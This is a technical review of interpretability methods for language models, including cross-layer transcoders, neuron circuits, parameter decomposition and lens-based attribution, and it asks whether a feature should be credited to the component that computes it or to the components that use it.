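Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, the $W_{dec,s}$ are the vectors it writes at each layer, and $W_{enc,t}$ is the direction $t$ reads. The matrix $J$ maps a vector from layer $\ell$ at the position of $s$ to layer $\ell_t$ at the position of $t$. It sums over every route through the residual stream and the attention heads, treating each head as a fixed linear map. No route passes through another MLP, so each edge measures a direct effect of $s$ on $t$. The edges into $t$ add up to the value of $t$ before the threshold.

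This is the same kind of sum as direct feature attribution, with earlier features in place of heads. But because it sums over $\ell$, one edge can combine what many MLPs wrote. An edge from a layer-1 feature to a layer-15 feature may represent something that layer 14 wrote, and the edge alone doesn't show this.

Because attention heads appear only inside edges, no feature in such a graph can originate in a head. This is harmless for the GPT-J heads that carry numbers to the last position, since they are copiers, but it is a problem for features that heads compute by matching tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Their graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but does not show that a head attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came just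 before it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns by pairs of interacting features.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them. In one case, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the refusal features. With CLTs, less of the influence on the output starts in error nodes than with per-layer transcoders. In a representative pair of graphs, 61% of that influence led back to the prompt's tokens with a CLT, and 37% with per-layer transcoders. The rest began in error nodes. Part of the CLT's advantage comes from shorter paths, since every extra step is another chance to reach an error node. In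 another pair of graphs, paths averaged 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

Full graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, counting indirect paths. This pruning selects features by their functional role, but each remaining feature is still placed at the layer its encoder reads from.

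### When a CLT skips a real step

Merging seven Copenhagen features into one seems reasonable, but merging steps that do different things also lowers the same loss. A CLT's encoder is nonlinear, like an SAE's, so it can compute something at layer 1 that the model only computes at layer 5. Its decoders can then write the result wherever the model's MLPs would have.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small network with hand-set weights. The network has four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first MLP has four neurons. Two compare $a$ with $b$, using $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$, and the other two compare $c$ with $d$ in the same way. Each neuron writes 1 when the first input in its expression is +1 and the second is −1, and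 0 otherwise. The second MLP has one neuron, which adds these four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it writes 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both MLPs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. According to a longer account on LessWrong, it used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Per-layer transcoders instead learned a second-layer feature that reads only the four intermediate values, as the real neuron does. In this case, the CLT wrongly attributes the answer to the first MLP, though only the second computes it.

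Intervening on the intermediate values distinguishes the original model from the CLT's version. On a yes input, exactly two of these values are 1. Setting one of them to 0 between the layers leaves a sum of 1, so the second neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$ and the answer changes from 1 to 0. In the CLT's version, the answer would stay at 1 because it comes directly from the inputs.

One commenter on the LessWrong post asked how much an unfaithful circuit matters if the CLT always gives the right output, and suggested testing it on inputs other than +1 and −1. On this view, unfaithfulness is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that two procedures can agree on every input and still be different, as with two ways of multiplying. For attribution, it seems right to require that the procedure match as well as the output, because the aim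 is to identify which component computed the feature.

The incentive comes from the sparsity term. If a feature has $N$ decoder vectors of equal length $r$, their concatenation has length $r\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate features with one such vector each would add $rN$ to the penalty (before tanh levels off). An active feature can therefore write to more layers with little added penalty. The researchers suggest summing the lengths of the decoder vectors instead, or letting features write only to the next few layers. A commenter who had tried the first idea on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread over layers, so the square root may be only part of the cause.

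### Evidence from language models

The circuits in language models aren't known in advance, so the evidence there is less direct. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small under matched conditions. With the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. They also traced predictions of Gemma-2-2B with existing transcoders. Nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the top prediction came from layers 0 and 1, whereas the per-layer transcoders' contributions came about equally from all depths. Both results fit the theory that CLTs skip steps, but they also fit the harmless explanation that CLTs merge long chains of copies into the earliest copy, as Ameisen and colleagues designed them to do.

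Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. In the per-layer transcoders' circuit, the model appears to combine knowledge of the licence with general grammar, including late features that are active on lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and in none of 20 controls. Reversing them at 0.7 times their strength changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT's circuit, which looked like pure memorisation.

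They acknowledge that the CLT could be right in this case and that the per-layer transcoders could be showing a step the model doesn't take. The steering experiment doesn't rule this out, because the features are in layers 22 and 25, near the end of the network, where a change reaches the output almost directly. The experiment shows that the directions affect the output, but not that the model goes through a general grammatical step to reach "sell".

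Ameisen and colleagues had raised the same worry about their Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the interaction also happens in the model, the CLT misrepresents it.

In a more systematic test, they ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts. The rank correlation between a feature's influence on later features, as calculated from the graph, and the measured effect of ablating it was 0.72. They also made the same small change to the original model and to the replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders did about equally well on direction. Both kinds of transcoder therefore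 seem usable for following a feature over a few layers but unreliable over many.

These tests have to avoid counting a feature's effects twice. This would happen if they added a CLT feature's decoder vectors at each layer as the original model runs, because the later vectors already stand for what later layers do in response to the feature. In the example network on the input (0, 0), this intervention first adds 1 to $d$. B copies the 1 to $e$, and the intervention adds another 1, making $e$ equal to 2. C then writes 6, the intervention adds 3, and the output is 9 instead of 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed up to a chosen layer. Only the layers after that can respond to the change, so the test can't check earlier steps.

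The size of a feature's decoder weights at each layer also doesn't reliably show which layers drive the feature. *fmxcoders* shows that crosscoders' decoder weights are spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determined whether a feature was active.

### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron's layer is part of the architecture, so circuits made of neurons avoid the problem of a second network that puts features in the wrong place. Many researchers had assumed that such circuits would be far too large to use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next verb should be plural. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. They then kept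 the top $k$, set everything else to its average, and measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference for the circuit $C$, for the whole model $M$, or with every node ablated ($\varnothing$). A perfect circuit scores 1. For completeness, they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, so the ideal score is 0.

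About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, which is about as few units as with SAE features. Two changes produced this result. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, right after the nonlinear step, instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output vector used in earlier comparisons. This change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated effects with RelP, which multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts by a gradient computed with attention patterns, normalisation and part of each neuron's own nonlinearity held fixed. All the scores come from the original model, so there are no error nodes.

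Ameisen and colleagues found transcoders much better than neurons, but they removed neurons with low activations. Arora and colleagues object that this doesn't test neurons under gradient-based tracing. The results from Arora and colleagues support the objection for circuit size, though they compared neurons with SAEs and did not test the two kinds of transcoder on the same benchmark.

Neuron circuits use both causal origin and functional role. Each neuron applies a nonlinearity at a known layer, so its activation has an exact origin, but neurons are chosen for the circuit by ranking their effects on the output. Circuits whose edges measured only direct effects reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, outperforming those whose edges measured total effects, which include effects through other neurons.

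A concept is harder to assign to a layer when several neurons share it. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B outputs "Austin". Arora and colleagues traced this to 257 neurons and sorted 23 of them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. One neuron in layer 23 was enough to change the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. But the "Texas" group has neurons in layers 6 and 21, and the "capital" group has neurons in layers 3, 4, 13, 16, 19 and 20. The architecture determines each neuron's layer, but the researcher still has to decide whether such a group represents one feature with several origins or several features with the same label.

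### Parts of the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations, so one part can span several layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta^*$ and look for parts $P_c$ that add up to it. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the parts with three losses. The first keeps the sum of the $P_c$ close to $\theta^*$. The second requires the few parts with the highest estimated effect on the output for a given input to reproduce that output without the others. The third keeps each part simple by penalising unnecessary directions and layers.

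One test of APD used a network in which it makes little sense to assign a function to a single layer. The network has 100 inputs and learns to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each one, with only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two successive MLPs. Because there are fewer neurons than functions, the functions have to share neurons, and each function uses neurons in both MLPs. APD found parts that mostly match the individual functions and include weights from both layers. The match was worse than in a version with one MLP, since more parts covered two functions and some functions needed several parts.

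In the example network, APD could put the weights of A, B and C into one part, because the network needs all three on (1, 1) and none of them on the other inputs. D's weights would form an unused remainder. This decomposition describes the path from input to output well, but it doesn't separate A, which computes the AND, from B, which copies it. APD attributes a feature to a mechanism based on the mechanism's role, and that mechanism includes both the feature's origin and everything needed to pass the feature on.

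Later versions scale better but give up some of the reach across layers. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into simple pieces and tests them with random partial ablations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built on it with a method called VPD, which also searches for the most damaging ablations. It writes each weight matrix as

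$$W^l \approx \sum_c U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top,$$

so each piece reads the stream or another activation along $V_c^l$ and writes along $U_c^l$. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is on a given input, from 0 to 1. The output should stay nearly the same when any combination of unnecessary pieces is weakened or removed. Testing every combination is stricter than removing all of them at once, because two pieces that cancel each other would pass the easier test.

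Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 pieces overall and 205 on a typical token. When the unnecessary pieces were randomly weakened, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. VPD needed fewer active pieces than transcoders for the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when all methods were trained for the same objective.

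Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix, so it has a definite layer. Bushnaq and colleagues can group pieces from several layers into larger components, but they rarely did so because the pieces were usually interpretable on their own. The language-model results are therefore stronger evidence about attention heads than about features spread over layers. In layer 1, head 1 attends most consistently to the previous token. But one pair of pieces, in the query and key matrices, produces this behaviour in several heads, so crediting the behaviour to head 1 alone would leave out the other heads' contribution. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

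The stricter ablation test also attributes a prediction to more of the network. For "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six pieces are enough to raise this to 0.895. Four of them carry information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb. But when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to weaken or restore the remaining pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a graph of 150 pieces, it was 0.443 under the same search. The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but much of the model's computation seems to suppress other words.

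Arora and colleagues didn't run this kind of test on their 200-neuron circuits, since they ablated all the other neurons together. VPD passes only when the search for damaging ablations is short. After 20 steps of searching, the output had changed moderately, and after 320 steps it no longer resembled the original.

VPD selects pieces by their effect on the output, as APD does, but its separate read and write directions let researchers change a piece's role without changing what activates it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece in layer 2 that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the logit of "o". The piece still responded to the start of an emoticon, but the model now tended to complete the emoticon as a surprised face.

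## Credit to the components that read the feature

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained an SAE on the MLP of a one-layer transformer. One of its features, labelled A/1/2357, is active on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. It also raises the logits of tokens such as "zc" and "qn", which are likely continuations of such strings. The obvious description is that A/1/2357 detects base64 and therefore makes these tokens more likely. But one could also describe it as a direction in which the MLP moves the output, one that happens to be useful mostly in base64.

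The description by output is closer to how this SAE works. The MLP is the last step before the output, so apart from normalisation, a fixed linear map turns its neurons' activations into changes in the logits. An SAE that splits up the activations is more or less splitting up those changes. The description by output also helps explain features that seem strange as detectors. The researchers found hundreds of features for the word "the", including A/1/1078 for "the" in texts on materials science. It is hard to see why a tiny model would need to detect that, but the feature raises the logits of words like "magnetic" and "coupling", which makes sense after such a "the".

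The argument doesn't carry over to deeper networks, where a feature's effect on the output also depends on what later components do with it. Attribution by role can then mean three things. One can credit the *immediate readers*, meaning every component whose output depends directly on the feature's value. One can credit only the components that turn the feature into output, as MLP layers 19 to 27 of GPT-J do with a + b. Or one can leave the components aside and describe the feature by its average effect on the output. For the feature that A writes to $d$ in the example network, the immediate readers are B and D, the component that turns it into output is C, and the average effect is to raise $o$ by 3. None of these answers mentions A. (Consumer theories of content, in philosophy, likewise look to a representation's users to settle what it represents.)

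### Immediate readers

An immediate reader need not be in the next layer, because the residual stream carries a feature's value to every later component. This makes immediate readers harder to find. The derivative of a component's output with respect to the feature is not enough to identify them because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, an ordinary derivative includes indirect effects as well as direct ones. In the example network, C's output rises by 3 for every unit of $d$, even though C reads only $e$.

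If we hold the outputs of all other components fixed, C's derivative is 0 and B's is 1, as they should be. D's derivative is also 0 on the input (1, 1), because $d - e - 0.5$ is negative there and stays negative when $d$ changes slightly. But D does read $d$, since it would write 2 if $e$ were 0. A derivative therefore finds only the readers that respond to small changes on the input where it is computed. D's weights show that it reads $d$, but not whether it will ever respond to it.

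### Direct logit attribution

To find the components that produce the output, researchers often use *direct logit attribution*. The logit of a token $y$ is the dot product of the final stream with a vector $u_y$, the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The final stream is a sum of component outputs, so if one ignores layer normalisation, the logit is a sum too. In the decomposition that *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses, it is

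$$\mathrm{logit}_y = u_y \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell} u_y \cdot \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \sum_{\ell} u_y \cdot \mathrm{MLP}_\ell .$$

This is the same calculation as direct feature attribution, but with an output token's direction in place of an SAE feature's, so the attention terms again split by head and source position.

In the example network, the output is the coordinate $o$. A and B write to other coordinates and D writes 0, so C gets credit for all 3 and A gets none, although the output would be 0 if A had not written to $d$. Oskin lists this as a limitation of direct credit, because a component that acts only by changing what later components compute never enters the ranking, however much the prediction depends on it. Late layers also get too much credit because they write more directly to the output. In Oskin's model, the later half of the layers got about twice the direct contribution of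 the earlier half, but removing the 16 top-ranked components changed 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier half.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* shows that the method is also misleading when later heads erase what earlier ones wrote. A more basic problem is that direct logit attribution measures each component's contribution to the output, which can be large even if the component doesn't depend on the feature at all. Finding the components that use the feature also requires changing its value and seeing which contributions change. Setting $d$ to 0 just after A runs lowers C's contribution from 3 to 0, so C turns this feature into output, even though it reads only B's copy.

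### Following a feature through later components

The *logit lens* applies the same idea to a feature's direction. It multiplies a vector from any layer by the unembedding matrix, skipping any layers in between, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) applies it to an SAE feature's decoder direction and treats the top 20 tokens as a faithful explanation of the feature's role. But for features in early layers, the list is often a jumble of word fragments.

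Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, attribute this partly to the indirect effects that the logit lens ignores. If feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ has activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $v_i$, the derivative of all the logits $y$ with respect to the activation is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} = U^\top \Big[\prod_{k>\ell} (I + J^k_{\mathrm{MLP}})(I + J^k_{\mathrm{Attn}})\Big] v_i ,$$

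where $U^\top$ is the unembedding matrix and each $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of one module's output with respect to its input. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the stream carrying the vector past the module unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every path to the output. The term with no $J$ in it is the logit lens, and the others add what the later modules do. (Lee and colleagues also run the calculation backwards from the encoder's direction, to find input tokens that would activate the feature.)

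In the example network, the logit lens gives A's feature a score of 0, because the output doesn't depend directly on $d$. The full product gives 3, all of it from the path through B and C.

Lee and colleagues tested their lists by fixing a feature at various strengths after neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They then counted how many of the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking were on the feature's list. Query Lens lists contained 15.2% of these tokens in GPT-2 Small and 10.6% in Gemma-3-270M, compared with 12.6% and 6.1% for the logit lens. Query Lens's relative advantage was larger for features further from the output, as one would expect if indirect effects matter more there. For one layer-0 feature in GPT-2 Small, the logit lens gave fragments such as "stru" and "gie", while Query Lens gave "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF".

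Counting later modules therefore helps, but 15.2% is only about four tokens out of 25. One likely reason is that a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, while fixing a feature at a high value is a large change. The formula also follows the effect at only one token position, so it leaves out what attention heads carry to later tokens.

The terms with exactly one $J$ describe how each later module responds to the feature itself, before any other module has changed it. Lee and colleagues used these terms to study whether different layers respond to the same features in the same way. They took 1,000 features from each layer of GPT-2 Small and computed the responses of all later layers. For each of the 66 pairs of layers, they fitted a linear map, limited to 64 dimensions, from feature directions to responses. Maps that ended at the same layer overlapped much more than maps that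 ended at different layers, and the overlap fell as the end layers got further apart.

They conclude that each layer reads features through its own small subspace. If this is right, two layers could use different parts of the same feature, which would complicate any attempt to credit the components that read it. But the overlap they report is between the maps' column spaces, and for maps written in this form, the column space contains the responses rather than the directions read. The result may therefore show that each layer writes in its own directions.

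### Averaging over many contexts

Query Lens takes its derivatives on one reference input, so the result can depend on that input. The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes an average instead. For each layer it uses the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

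where $t$ is the position of a small change in the stream and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over both positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's normalisation and unembedding gives a ranked list of tokens, those that the activation would make more likely, now or later, in an average context. With $J_\ell = I$, this is the logit lens again.

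The Anthropic researchers averaged because a derivative on one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with its particular use for the concept on that prompt, and they wanted only the general tendency. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although the model was writing neither.

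For A's feature in the example network, the derivative of the output is 3 on all four inputs, so averaging makes no difference. In language models, the average depends heavily on the choice of contexts. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted Jacobian lenses on English and Chinese text and applied them to the same internal states of Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses disagreed about the top token for every prompt, whereas lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed for at most 10%. The disagreement is partly about wording. In Qwen3.5-9B, English and German lenses disagreed about the top token for 87% of prompts at one layer. But when the token scores were split into features shared by many rows of the unembedding matrix, the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens for 81% of prompts at one layer. An average effect therefore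 seems more stable when described in terms of concepts than in terms of tokens.

The lens also works better on some models than on others. According to *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Query Lens, which doesn't average over a corpus, did better than the logit lens on GPT-2 Small. The tests differed, so this is only weak evidence that averaging caused the poor results.

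### Directions with many readers

The finding most relevant to attribution is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to use the directions picked out by the Jacobian lens, one for each token in the vocabulary, as a shared format that many components read and write. The Anthropic researchers measured how strongly each MLP responds to a direction on its own, compared with random directions. From about a third of the way through the network, MLPs responded up to about ten times as strongly to the lens's directions as to random ones. Their response to the directions that single neurons write stayed near the random level throughout the network.

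Some of this may follow from how the lens works, because its directions come from effects on the output, and a direction that later MLPs amplify will tend to have a large effect. The researchers therefore also looked at individual neurons' weights, using SAE features instead of the lens's directions. They sorted the features into six equal groups by how sharply the lens reads them, from a few clear tokens to a vague spread, and found the feature that best matched each neuron's input weights. By chance, each group would match 17% of neurons. In the layers where the effect peaked, the group with the sharpest readings matched up to 42%, and the group with the vaguest matched 6%. The pattern for output weights was similar but peaked in later layers. This test still uses the lens to sort the features, but it is better evidence that unusually many neurons read from and write to these directions.

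A small set of attention heads also seems to carry these directions between token positions. The researchers selected the 1% of heads in the middle layers that copied the directions most strongly and accurately. They found no comparable set for a rotated version of the directions, which keeps all the angles between them. Removing the selected heads left 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens in the top 25 at the worst-affected layers, while removing random heads from the same layers left 86%. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions (2% with random heads). But when the researchers added a concept to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything, removing the selected heads reduced the share of correct reports from 54% to 9%.

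A lens reading doesn't prove that the model uses a concept on a given prompt, as *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) points out, so an intervention is also needed. The Anthropic researchers intervened by asking the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapping its choice for another at every token position. They split each concept's vector into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A feature's role in verbal reports can therefore depend on a small part of its vector.

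Most features don't have this many readers. Excluding features that mainly produce the next token, at most about 15% of SAE features at any layer had sharp lens readings. Many of the others handle details such as the loop variable in code, and it may still be possible to find a few main readers for these.

### Pairing causes with effects

Some methods record what activates a component together with what it does to the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, give each neuron in a circuit an *attribution profile* of two vectors. For a neuron with activation $m$, the entries are

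$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Contrib}_j = m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m},$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$ and $y_j$ is the logit of a possible output token. The input attribution estimates how much of the activation comes from each input token, and the output contribution estimates how much the neuron adds to each logit.

Arora and colleagues designed the profiles to avoid what they call locality bias. Researchers usually describe a feature by the token where it is active and by its logit-lens tokens, but its causes and effects may lie elsewhere in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activations well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token.

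ADAG then groups neurons with similar profiles. It computes one similarity for inputs and one for outputs, sets negative values to 0 and takes the harmonic mean, which is low if either similarity is low. Both similarities matter because neurons with similar causes often have opposite effects. When Arora and colleagues joined the input and output vectors and used standard clustering methods, 14% to 20% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposed effects on the output, compared with 0.1% for their own method. They also tested descriptions of eight groups by measuring how well a language model could predict the profiles from them. People seem to be better at describing what activates a group than what it does, as their descriptions reached an average correlation of 0.78 for inputs but only 0.65 for outputs. Automatic descriptions reached 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs.

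In neuroscience, a neuron's *receptive field* is what it responds to, and its *projective field* is its effect on what comes after. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) defines a neuron's contribution as the two combined. The simplest version is the activation times the derivative of the output, as in ADAG. Most of the paper uses integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a path from a baseline to the real input, so that the contributions in a layer add up to the output.

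Their method, CODEC, trains an SAE on these contributions instead of on activations. Its features are therefore groups of neurons that affect the output together, similar to how the output-based description treats A/1/2357. Melander and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 images. At every layer, fewer channels (sets of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image) had large contributions than had large activations. A strongly active channel could also count against the predicted class, which its activation alone would not show. CODEC's features corresponded to image classes more closely than features trained on activations did, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues also needed to remove fewer channels to eliminate the model's ability to recognise one class when they chose the channels by contribution.

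On the input (1, 1), the rules give the following results for the example network.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reader of $d$ | no | yes | no | yes, but it writes 0 |
| Direct logit attribution | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Activation times derivative | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, A, B and C each get the full 3 because they are successive steps on one path, so adding up their scores would count the same output three times. CODEC avoids this by analysing each layer separately. ADAG would put A, B and C in one group, because they depend on the same inputs in the same proportions and affect the same output, which gives their profiles a similarity of 1. A profile of causes and effects therefore can't be used to distinguish the component that computes a feature from those that pass it on.

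### Several readers, none, or different ones

Attribution by role assigns a feature to a single component only if the feature has one main reader. For the directions of the Jacobian lens, crediting the immediate readers would spread a feature over much of the network. One could give each reader a share of the credit according to how strongly it responds, but this would describe how the feature is connected without identifying the component it belongs to. For such features, it is more useful to describe the average effect than to assign them to a component.

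Attribution by role credits no component for a feature that nothing reads. If A also wrote its result to a sixth coordinate that no later component reads and that doesn't affect the output, attribution by origin would still credit A. Real MLPs can contain something similar. They usually have more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the output matrix maps some patterns of neuron activity to zero. An SAE trained on the neurons could find a feature in such a pattern, and that feature would seem to have an origin but no role, because nothing outside the MLP can respond to it.

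The components that read a feature can also change with the prompt. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. In this example, they asked it to name either the country described or a different country. When they removed the implied concept's lens direction in the earlier middle layers, the model could still name the concept. But when the task was to avoid the concept, the model gave it about five times as often as before. On average, the "France" direction makes the model more likely to say "France", but when the model had to avoid that answer, later components apparently used the direction to do so. Describing the feature by its average effect would get its role on such a prompt backwards, and a list of the components that read it for one question could be wrong for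 the other.

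## Whether what triggers a feature predicts what it does

Researchers usually describe a feature by the inputs that activate it most strongly. These inputs predict what some features do later in the network, but not what many others do, and this depends largely on how deep in the network the feature is. If they were reliable predictors for all features, the choice between origin and role would matter little for describing a feature.

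Sometimes a feature's triggers and effects differ but make sense together. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. The feature seems to promote phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither the inputs nor the outputs would suggest on their own.

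### Two descriptions of the same feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a language model to describe SAE features and neurons from Gemma-2 2B, two versions of Llama-3.1 8B, and GPT-2 Small. They based some descriptions on the texts that activate the feature most, and others on the feature's logit-lens tokens or the tokens whose logits changed most when the feature was fixed at a high value.

Each description was then tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the model containing the feature continued openings such as "I think" with that feature amplified, and then with each of two random features amplified instead. A judge model picked which of the three sets of texts matched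 the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for descriptions based on the logit lens. The gap between the input and output tests was much larger for neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama, where the best descriptions based on activating texts passed the input test 89.8% of the time and the output test only 39% of the time. So a description that accurately captures what triggers a neuron can predict very little about its effects. Even the best descriptions of MLP features passed the output test only 45% to 50% of the time, so part of the problem is that these features' effects are hard to describe by any method.

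Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. For another 23%, the two complemented each other, as in the war example, and for 13% they had no clear relation. The share of unrelated pairs might be higher among features that are harder to describe.

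A feature's outputs can also help find its triggers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never activated on a large reference set of texts and wrote up to 1,600 prompts for each, based on its output tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream but only 9.1% of those from MLPs. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the marker that opens a text. This suggests that a feature's triggers and outputs often share some vocabulary, at least in the residual stream. But with so many attempts per feature, a comparison with random tokens would help show how strong this evidence is.

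### Reading both sides from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare triggers and effects using only the weights. They treat an SAE feature as a pair of directions, the encoder direction $w_i$ that it reads and the decoder direction $v_i$ that it writes, and score every token in the vocabulary against each:

$$s_i^{\mathrm{in}} = W_E\, w_i, \qquad s_i^{\mathrm{out}} = U^\top\, \mathrm{Norm}(v_i).$$

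The rows of $W_E$ are the token embeddings, $U^\top$ is the unembedding matrix, and Norm is the model's final normalisation. A token has a high input score if its embedding points along the feature's encoder direction, so the token tends to activate the feature. The output score is the same logit lens calculation as before.

Liu and Deng call a feature *semantic* on its input or output side if its top ten tokens there have similar spellings and embeddings, and if the scores concentrate on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B has "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice" among its top output tokens. Labels from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which was given only the top five tokens, mostly matched these, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

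In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, about a quarter of features were semantic on the output side. This share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, and the input share followed a similar U shape. In Llama-3.1-8B, the input share was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network, while the output share started near zero and passed 50% at the last layer. The shares depend on the chosen thresholds. In Gemma-2, the average output share ranged from 50% with the loosest thresholds to 10% with the strictest, but its pattern across layers hardly changed.

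Much of the difference between the models comes from *tied embeddings*. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and the final vector into logits, so $W_E = U^\top$, whereas Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices. The encoder and decoder directions of Gemma's SAE features are also similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B (about 0.55 in early layers), while Llama's are much less similar. If a Gemma feature's two directions were identical, its two token lists would be too, apart from normalisation. The lists therefore can't easily distinguish a Gemma feature that recognises "freezer" from one that predicts it. The features on the left side of Gemma's U-shaped curve may well be mostly recognisers, like those in Llama's early layers, and the two models' features may differ less in what they do than it appears from the curves.

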